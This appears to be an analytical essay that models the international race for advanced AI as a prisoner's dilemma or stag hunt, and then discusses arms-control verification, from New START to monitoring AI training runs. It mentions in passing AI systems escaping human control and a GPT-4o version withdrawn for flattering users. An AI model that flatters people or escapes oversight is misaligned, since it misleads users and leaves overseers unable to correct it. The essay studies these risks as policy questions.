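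A related idea would automatically disable important American systems if the United States struck first, much as snapback restored sanctions on Iran. This needs a trigger that nobody can fool, since a false alarm could cripple the country's defences. Weapons that work only in defence, which Patell and Guest call active shields, pose the same difficulty. It is easier to build a missile that shuts down when it crosses a border than one that can detect whether its owner is under attack. Rivals would also have to know that the United States had no large stock of weapons without this restriction.

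Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would agree to any of these arrangements today. Their case for restraint rests more on its rivals' uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival sees a 50% chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that it would then abuse it. The rival therefore sees a 15% risk of abuse overall. If it would attack only at a risk above 10%, the United States could avert an attack by lowering the 60% estimate to 40%, without proving that it would never abuse its superiority. A mixture of imperfect measures might be enough.

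They add that rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up. This is true of a rival that keeps racing, but a country that agrees to hold back gives up its best chance of catching up. It would need a much longer assurance, or a continuing share of the technology so that it could return to the race if the leader broke its word.

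## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Rivals in a stag hunt only need to convince each other that they will hold back. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating, so it matters which game the AI race is. R is better than S in both games, but T is better than C only in a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of an American race usually argue that if the United States stops, China will carry on and win, which shows only that R is better than S. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to show that the United States should race even if it knew that China had stopped.

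Whether T is better than C depends on how much winning is worth and how likely racing is to end in a disaster for both sides, such as losing control of an AI system. If C is better, the outcome also depends on what each side believes about the other. Most of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it.

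### Raising the shared risk

Suppose two countries can each hold back or race to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one builds it safely, the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which may be negative. With probability r, the country that builds it loses control of it, and both countries lose D. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The payoffs are then

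C = 0

T = (1 − r)W − rD

R = (1 − r)(W + L)/2 − rD

S = (1 − r)L − rD.

Racing alone is better than mutual restraint when (1 − r)W is greater than rD, which rearranges to

r < W / (W + D).

Below that level of risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that losing hurts at least as much as winning helps. Above it, the race is a stag hunt. With the table's invented values of W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9, the game changes at a 10% risk.

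| Chance of disaster | T | C | R | S | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 15% | −0.50 | 0 | −1.35 | −2.20 | Stag hunt | 63% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | 0 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Stag hunt | 11% |

At 5%, a country does better by racing even if it is certain its rival has stopped. At 15%, racing alone leaves it worse off than mutual restraint, and it will hold back if it is at least 63% confident that its rival will too.

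Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad disaster would be compared with winning, as well as how likely it is. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 50%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk makes it a stag hunt.

L, the payoff from losing, does not appear in the inequality because a country that knows its rival has stopped doesn't have to fear losing. Fear of losing therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing would be, but it does make restraint harder to reach. If L falls from −1 to −3 when the risk is 20%, the confidence a country needs that its rival will stop rises from 44% to 62%.

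A country may also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, gives the example of a country that sees a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and gives it more say over the world that follows. If the rival goes slowly, rushing raises that risk from 10% to 50%.

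Suppose a country values extinction at 0 and a world it shapes itself at 1, and that going slowly leads to a world halfway between what the two sides want. The country should then match a slow rival as long as it values a world shaped by that rival at more than about 0.11. A government that sees its rival's victory as hardly better than extinction is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Slower AI instead of none

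In the first example, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes instead that exactly one country is certain to build AGI. In this report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less attention to reducing risks.

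The country that builds AGI first gets W and the other gets L, which is positive here because the second country can also use the technology. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below 50%, of finishing first anyway. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost h. This gives

C = (W + L)/2

T = (1 − x)W + xL − h

R = (W + L)/2 − h

S = xW + (1 − x)L − h.

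T is therefore greater than C, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma, when

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > h.

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by going faster than a careful rival. If that gain is smaller than the shared cost, the game is a stag hunt, and a country should hold back only if its confidence that the rival will do the same is at least the gain divided by the cost. Suppose W is 10, L is 2 and x is 25%, so the gain is 2. With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are T = 7, C = 6, R = 5 and S = 3, a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, they are T = 5, C = 6, R = 3 and S = 1, a stag hunt in which each side needs 67% confidence.

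The model assumes that the two countries are identical, have the same information and choose only once. Abraham and colleagues relax the last assumption in a second version, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI investments until it does. With these returns, the game may no longer be a stag hunt. In the case with a shared cost of 3, suppose each round is a year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year. If both countries fix their policies in advance, mutual restraint breaks down once a lone racer can earn an extra 0.11 a year before AGI arrives, which is less than 2% of what C is worth. A country may therefore race for this earlier revenue even if it prefers mutual restraint to winning the race for AGI.

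The report lists a long expected wait among the conditions that help restraint. Under its formula, a long wait helps only if a country is also better off holding back than racing during the wait. If the country is better off racing, as it may be when its companies sell AI services, a longer wait makes restraint harder.

Restraint is considerably easier to sustain when countries can retaliate. Suppose each country responds to a breach by racing from then on, and payoffs before AGI arrives are the same whatever the countries do. Restraint then holds even with a shared cost of 1. A cheater has an advantage for only one year, in which the chance of AGI is 10%, so it gains 0.2 on average. After that year, it faces the shared cost of 1 whenever AGI arrives. This assumes that the other country notices the breach within a year and that the cheater's head start doesn't carry over into later years.

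### If states want only to survive

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the AI race is a stag hunt. They accept the premises of those who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

If so, they argue, a state that races runs a serious risk of war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the system is finished. The state is also more likely to lose control of its system, since only very rapid progress could leave every other military so far behind, and rapid progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Finally, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own government,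 so an American victory might end American democracy.

In their payoff table, C is 10, T is 2, R is 1 and S is 0. With these payoffs, each side needs only 11% confidence that the other will hold back, which is why they think even imperfect monitoring would be enough. The numbers are only illustrative, and another of their examples requires much more confidence. In it, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and is 90% sure it could control it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and regards a Chinese success as no better than a loss of control. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% risk, so the United States builds. This is still a stag hunt, but the United States would have to be 90% confident that China would hold back before doing so itself.

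The argument depends largely on the assumption that states want only to survive. Such a state is already safe from a foreign superintelligence if its rival has really stopped, and it would gain little from owning one, so W is close to zero. Katzke and Futerman can then argue that any appreciable chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home makes restraint the better choice. W is larger for a government that also wants to dominate its region or expects great wealth and medical advances from the technology, and its best choice again depends on the size of the risk. The same is true of a government that wants only security but fears that its rival may start again in a few years.

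### When the leader pauses and the follower races

If one country is well ahead of the other, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma for the follower but not for the leader, according to the model in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

Each state chooses to pause or to race. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. Both states lose D in a disaster, and D can be larger than 1. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of disaster. A state that pauses can still win, and its win is always safe, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to a ban, although the preprint calls it a moratorium.

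The possible outcomes fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both may race or both may pause, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races. The table applies the preprint's formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and the better-placed side usually wins.

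| Cost of disaster, D | Evenly matched states | Leader has an 88% chance if both choose the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The second row is the most interesting. When D is 2 and one state has a clear lead, the payoffs are as follows.

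| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| T, when it alone races | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| C, when both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| R, when both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| S, when it alone pauses | 0.51 | −0.26 |

The leader pauses and the follower races. Whatever the follower does, the leader does better by pausing, because it is likely to win anyway and going carefully avoids a disaster that would spoil its victory. The follower's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. When the leader pauses, racing instead of pausing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth some risk of disaster.

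When the follower races, it gains 0.09 and the leader loses 0.37. The leader could therefore pay the follower to pause as well and still be better off. But as in Stafford and Trager's model, the follower would have to believe that the payments will continue once it has fallen too far behind to threaten anyone.

The leader has a reason to pause alone only because, in the model, the risk depends entirely on how careful the winner is. In the RAND model, both sides face the extra risk as soon as either accelerates, so a country that holds back alone makes nobody safer. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the kind of disaster. A careful leader can avoid losing control of its own system, but it can't prevent an accident in a reckless rival's laboratory before the race ends. Carlsmith calls this unilateral caution "burning a lead" and points out that it lasts only as long as the lead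 does.

Roussel and colleagues derive the 15% figure from surveys of researchers, but those surveys don't measure how much more dangerous racing is than careful development, which is what the model needs. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, and an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. If the risk is 5%, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause only when disaster is about 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times at 15%.

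The model is also less informative about uncertainty than the preprint suggests. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes more attractive when states are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas, one side always builds it. Greater uncertainty only makes the winner more random, which reduces the value of extra speed. That result is sensible for close, unpredictable contests, but it doesn't show what a state should do if superintelligence may be impossible.

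### Does winning bring decisive power?

Advocates of racing usually place a very high value on winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence could provide such an advantage only if it produced a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and if it overcame nuclear deterrence. They assume it would do both to show what follows.

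In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, even for a country with more soldiers, better drones or a much larger economy. To overcome this deterrent, a country with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

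To disarm a well-prepared enemy, an AI system would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. However intelligent the system was, it would have no real test from which to estimate its chances. The enemy could make the problem harder by using decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks.

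Defence is even harder, because an enemy facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small bombs across the border, as criminals smuggle drugs, or send them into a port on underwater drones. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals and presidents, but he thinks nuclear deterrence would then be among the lesser worries.

If he is right, winning helps a country less and losing hurts it less. Suppose that in the first example, at a 5% risk of disaster, W falls from 1 to 0.3 and L rises from −1 to −0.3. T is then −0.17, which is below C, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt in which each side needs to be at least 63% confident that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

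There is still a good case that winning would be worth a lot. Abraham and colleagues mention new markets, influence over technical standards and diplomatic leverage, none of which requires disarming anyone. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons to protect them. Fearon himself thinks that whoever first masters AI targeting might be able to seize territory that a nuclear power values but would not risk its cities for. His example is a Chinese attack on American forces early in a war over Taiwan. He expects the other side to find countermeasures, but deploying them would take time. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, argues that AI could change the military balance within weeks or months, whereas the nuclear powers had years to learn to coexist.

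Fearon's argument is strong against the claim that the winner could safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival, but it doesn't show that winning is worth almost nothing. It also removes some of the reasons for restraint. A government that trusts its deterrent has less reason to attack a rival's AI project, and an AI that can't defeat a nuclear power may do less damage if it escapes control. Fearon takes no position on loss of control. He worries most that AGI will help terrorists and small groups make biological weapons. This would threaten both superpowers whoever wins the race, and he thinks it could give them a common interest in keeping such abilities from spreading.

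### Is restraint better than a fast race?

In every model so far, mutual restraint (C) is better for both sides than a race (R). If a fast race were better for both, neither would want an agreement or need to solve the problem of trust.

Sarah Kreps comes close to this view in the same volume. She argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The faster countries get through this period, the less time they have to make a fatal mistake. Once they have AGI, they could also use it to predict how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions.

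Kreps assumes that governments can observe some of their rivals' progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power they use. She concedes that a country that is open about its progress may lose out to one that hides it. This is a serious problem because the more valuable it is to finish first, the more each country gains from secrecy. Her argument also supports openness at least as well as it supports speed, since rivals that developed AI slowly and openly would also know how much progress the others had made.

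Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, because competitors cut corners to stay ahead. He reports that outside testers now typically get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier some companies held models back for months. Better testing methods could explain part of this change, but then companies would also be fixing more of the known faults before release, and he sees no sign of that. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered its users. This is fair evidence that competition makes companies less careful, but it is weaker evidence about states, and the faults he describes are far from catastrophic.

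Among the higher-stakes risks, Brundage fears that automated weapons could start a war before anyone can intervene, that a state might strike first for fear of falling behind, or that people could lose control of an AI system. He and Kreps also expect very different timetables, which affects how long each expects the uncertainty to last. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects computers to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

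Settling their disagreement would require knowing whether a faster race adds more risk than it removes by shortening the uncertain period. Suppose, for illustration, that this period carries a 1% chance of a disastrous crisis each year. Shortening it from ten years to three would reduce the total risk of such a crisis from about 10% to 3%. The fast race would still be worse if haste raised the chance of some other disaster by more than about 7 percentage points.

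Carlsmith uses a similar calculation to estimate how long a pause would be worthwhile. Delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and protect civilisation from other threats. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing control of AI by between 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

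Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Even a high risk of disaster therefore doesn't justify an endless pause, because the case for pausing depends on how much safer each additional year makes us. If the research stalls, waiting only adds to the other dangers.

That calculation assumes a pause that works perfectly and has no side effects. Carlsmith's main worry about restraint in practice is that it would concentrate power. To enforce it, governments might merge all advanced AI work into one project, or let one country become strong enough to police the rest. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states that cheat or use the pause to catch up.

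Such costs lower C. In the first example, at a 20% risk of disaster, an agreement that lowers C by 0.5 for each side raises the confidence needed from 44% to 62%. If it lowers C by more than 1.0, T is greater than C, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A badly designed agreement can therefore give its members a new reason to cheat.

### Acting on beliefs

Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face. Suppose the true risk in the first example is 20% and A knows it, but B thinks it is 2%. B expects 0.80 from racing alone, so it races whatever A does. A then races too, because it expects −1.80 from racing and −2.60 from holding back. One overconfident government is enough to start a race that it would not have wanted if it had known the true risk. Carlsmith adds that a government that dismisses the danger altogether may not want an agreement even if everyone would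 keep it.

Two governments that both see the danger may still race if one doubts that the other sees it. Suppose each correctly puts the risk at 20%, but A thinks there is a 60% chance that B puts it at 2% and will therefore race. A is then at most 40% confident that B will hold back. A needs to be 44% confident to hold back itself, so it races, even though B sees the same risk. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

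Governments can also be wrong about the value of winning. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that leaders who fear a rival's AI will soon be able to disarm them may attack to prevent it, even if no AI could ever do so. European governments made a similar mistake before 1914, when they believed that attackers had the advantage. Even if Fearon's argument is sound, it won't restrain American and Chinese leaders if they believe Aschenbrenner.

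Roussel and colleagues think beliefs are moving in a helpful direction. More than 30,000 people signed a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Later that year, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, and President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. These events are good evidence that worry has spread, but they don't show that any government considers a disaster bad enough to outweigh the advantages of winning. The declaration didn't limit anyone's research, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

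Decision-makers' payoffs may also differ from their countries'. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration faces an election every four years, so it may care more about looking weak this year than about a disaster in the next decade. The RAND model's example of early revenue shows that a small incentive can be enough to change a decision.

A little more pessimism about the rival can also lead a government to race instead of holding back. At a 20% risk of disaster, the American government should hold back if it is 50% confident that China will too, but race if it is only 40% confident.

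## Capability that is hard to observe

Monitoring can make a government more confident that its rival is holding back, but governments often refuse to let rivals watch them closely, even when they have nothing to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this refusal is the main reason states seldom limit their arms.

Arming poses the same puzzle that Fearon raised about war, because two states that arm against each other could often have reached the same bargain without the expense. Arming took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why states fail to reach these bargains, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it. But inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. A team checking a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base.

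### Two requirements that can conflict

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, divide some benefit in every round. B can secretly try to build a new weapon, and if it succeeds it can demand a larger share. A can respond with force, sanctions or arms of its own, all of which waste resources. A can also offer B a better share for as long as B doesn't arm. B chooses whether to admit inspectors. If it doesn't, A has to rely on spies and satellites.

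Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is 10 a round and each side values the next round at 90% of the present one. The whole future is then worth 100. In a conflict today, A would get 70 and B 20, and the other 10 would be lost. Each attempt to build the weapon reduces B's payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success. Once armed, B could secure 80.

A secret attempt is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 4.4, to B. The most A can offer B for complying is the 10 that conflict would destroy, which is worth 9 when it is a round away. B loses this reward if the weapon appears or if A detects the attempt. B will therefore comply if

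9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × detection rate) ≥ 4.4,

which requires a detection rate of at least 43%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

If A's own intelligence would detect only 20% of B's attempts to build the weapon, B has to admit inspectors. But anything else the inspectors learn strengthens A in a conflict, so A may prefer to attack while B is exposed. B can also throw the inspectors out and build the weapon openly. The security requirement is the limit on how much B can reveal before the deal fails. With these figures, no division of the benefit keeps both sides in the deal once inspections raise A's payoff from conflict above about 75.

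| What A learns besides compliance | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 100% | Yes |
| A little: 10 more points of detection move 1 from B to A in a conflict | 46% | 71% | Yes |
| A lot: 10 more points of detection move 3 from B to A | 55% | 37% | No |

In the last row, any inspection good enough to reassure A would be too dangerous for B, which is the transparency-security trade-off. The level of detection needed also rises down the table, because B gains less from the deal when A is stronger.

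Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, however tempting the weapon. That result depends on their assumption that B can't make much progress before A responds. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, cheating would be worth 15.2 to B, and even certain detection wouldn't deter B.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on what else is kept nearby. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and often civilian. But turning that material into a bomb is small-scale work that could be done at many military bases and disguised as tests of ordinary explosives, so a ban on it would require inspectors at all of those bases.

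### Palaces, warships and missiles

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States could not be sure of that because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the United States.

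Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, much as Acheson had taken Soviet objections to NATO as evidence of guilt.

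Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The recordings are good evidence about Saddam's motives, but they can't support a conclusion this strong. An American government that wanted him gone for other reasons might have invaded anyway, and Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

The treaties between the world wars show how the trade-off determines which weapons states agree to limit. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval powers could count one another's without inspections. Britain's Admiralty accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, because it was sure to notice large ones. Aircraft were harder to monitor, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors had managed to supervise German disarmament after 1918, and France wanted similar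 inspections for any wider agreement. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Its ministers worried that France, a friendly power, would doubt British promises of protection if it learned this.

During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

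That last detail is awkward for the theory. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can cite secrecy instead. Their three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is clearly common in important races, but it is harder to say how often it was the decisive obstacle.

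### What New START's inspectors could see

Meeting both requirements took a lot of work under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to meet its main limits of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile.

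Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and bases, with an identifying number for every missile and bomber. Inspectors could check the lists in up to 18 short-notice visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and their hosts showed them its warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing the design. If the hosts said an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

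These visits could never confirm the total, but they made lying risky. If 5% of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, ten random checks would have a 40% chance of finding at least one, and twenty would have a 64% chance. The treaty also set up a joint commission where the two sides could discuss anything that looked wrong before accusing each other in public.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said it was absurd to expect Russia to admit American inspectors to bomber bases that Ukraine had attacked with what he claimed was Western help. The argument was partly a pretext, since he also wanted to pressure Ukraine's supporters. But inspections did pose a greater danger to Russia once the United States was arming Ukraine.

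American officials later reported that they couldn't confirm Russia was still below the warhead limit. They thought it might have gone slightly over, but they were highly confident there had been no large breach. Satellites and spies could therefore still rule out the violations that mattered most, at least for a few years. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer didn't include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force.

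### When an honest party sets off the alarm

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A may fail to detect B's cheating but never suspects B of cheating when B has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because B might be punished even if it complied. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the size of this effect.

Suppose that everyone can see what A does, while A watches B through an imperfect monitoring system. The system raises an alarm with probability d in a round when B races, and a false alarm with probability f in a round when B holds back. Let δ be the weight B puts on the next round (written as w earlier). Both sides hold back until there is an alarm, then race forever.

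While the agreement lasts, each round is worth C − R more to B than a race. An honest B keeps the agreement alive into the next round with probability 1 − f, so the agreement as a whole is worth

(C − R) / [1 − δ(1 − f)]

more than racing. If B cheats for one round, it gains T − C but raises the chance of losing all this from f to d. Restraint therefore holds if

δ(d − f)(C − R) / [1 − δ(1 − f)] ≥ T − C.

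With perfect monitoring (d = 1 and f = 0), the next round must count for at least 0.32, as before. The table uses the same payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0) and δ = 0.9. Restraint holds when B's expected future losses from cheating are at least 0.7.

| Detection rate, d | False-alarm rate, f | Future loss from cheating | Does restraint hold? | Average life of the agreement if B is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
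| 50% | 0% | 6.75 | Yes | Unlimited |
| 50% | 10% | 2.84 | Yes | 10 rounds |
| 30% | 10% | 1.42 | Yes | 10 rounds |
| 30% | 20% | 0.48 | No | – |
| 90% | 40% | 1.47 | Yes | 2.5 rounds |

Monitoring that misses half of all cheating can be good enough, as long as it rarely accuses an honest party. False alarms give B less to lose by cheating, because B may be punished even if it complies, and because the agreement it would protect by complying is likely to end soon anyway.

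The last row shows why more sensitive monitoring isn't always better. Analysts can catch more cheating by treating weaker evidence as proof, but they will also accuse more innocent parties. Between the second row and the last, detection rises from 50% to 90%, but the deterrent falls by half.

An alarm is often weak evidence of cheating. If B cheats in 5% of rounds, an alarm from the system in the second row is correct only 21% of the time. If the deterrent works perfectly, B never cheats and every alarm is false. A must still punish B after an alarm, because otherwise B could cheat and claim the alarm was false.

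A shorter punishment reduces the waste. With the second row's monitoring, both sides need to race for only two rounds after an alarm before holding back again. The agreement is then worth 12.8 more than permanent racing, compared with 7.9 if a single alarm ends it. A follow-up inspection would be better still, if B can tolerate one. New START's commission partly served this purpose by giving each side a chance to explain. Without that kind of access in Iraq in 2002, American intelligence agencies took the lack of direct evidence as a sign of how well Iraq concealed its weapons.

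### When civilian and military uses look alike

Monitoring is especially likely to produce mistakes when a weapon resembles something harmless. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines this problem across 24 military technologies. Nearly all of them have civilian uses, so the paper compares them on how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and on integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

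| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements, but with outside observation or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 and recent drones: no agreements limiting them |

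Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it, even though a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The plant has few links to the rest of the economy or the armed forces, so inspectors who visit it learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they raised no wider military objection.

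As satellites became more useful, limits on them became harder to verify without exposing other military systems. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. When the two sides discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might settle such questions but would reveal too much about other American systems.

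The two theories give different reasons why a freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964 but the superpowers agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, whereas by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. Both changes probably helped. The second is more encouraging for new technologies, because governments can choose to make their weapons easier to recognise.

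The pattern across the 24 technologies is suggestive, but some of the evidence is weak. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although few governments would probably have wanted to ban them anyway. The dead zone contains only five cases, and in one of them, biological weapons, states did agree to a ban, though without any means of verifying it.

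### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. An algorithm that plans deliveries can also plan an attack, and an inspector would need access to the code to tell which it was being used for. That access could reveal how the inspected country's weapons work and what its companies sell.

An essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues proposes giving up on limiting AI itself. Instead, the leading states and companies would form a cartel to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might put a hidden digital mark in every military system, run these systems on separate chips and networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a form people can audit. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members. The cartel would be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members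 coordinate their exports of nuclear technology.

Companies would join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Timber producers accept environmental certification because some buyers pay more for certified wood. Governments that buy a lot of AI could create similar incentives.

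Vaynman and Volpe set demanding conditions for this cartel. Members must be unable to keep a lead secret for long or gain a large advantage by cheating, and the rules must not expose company secrets. These conditions don't hold in the situation that worries people most about superintelligence, in which the first country to build it gains decisive power. The cartel also addresses only part of the danger, because marking the AI in a missile makes such missiles easier to count but doesn't slow the development of a general system that its makers can't control.

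### What outsiders can see of AI development

The dead zone describes finished AI software better than it describes the training of the largest systems, which requires a great deal of equipment. A hundred thousand advanced AI chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, draw 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the buildings, cooling plant and electrical substations. Only a few companies can make the chips, so their sales records give a rough idea of how many each country has.

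Governments could also require developers to declare their large training runs, including the dates and the number of chips used. These declarations would give inspectors specific claims to verify, as New START's lists did.

Most of what happens inside a data center is invisible from outside. Satellite images can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company can use a powerful model internally for months without announcing it. Researchers can test new algorithms on a few hundred chips, and a better algorithm may be only a few pages of code.

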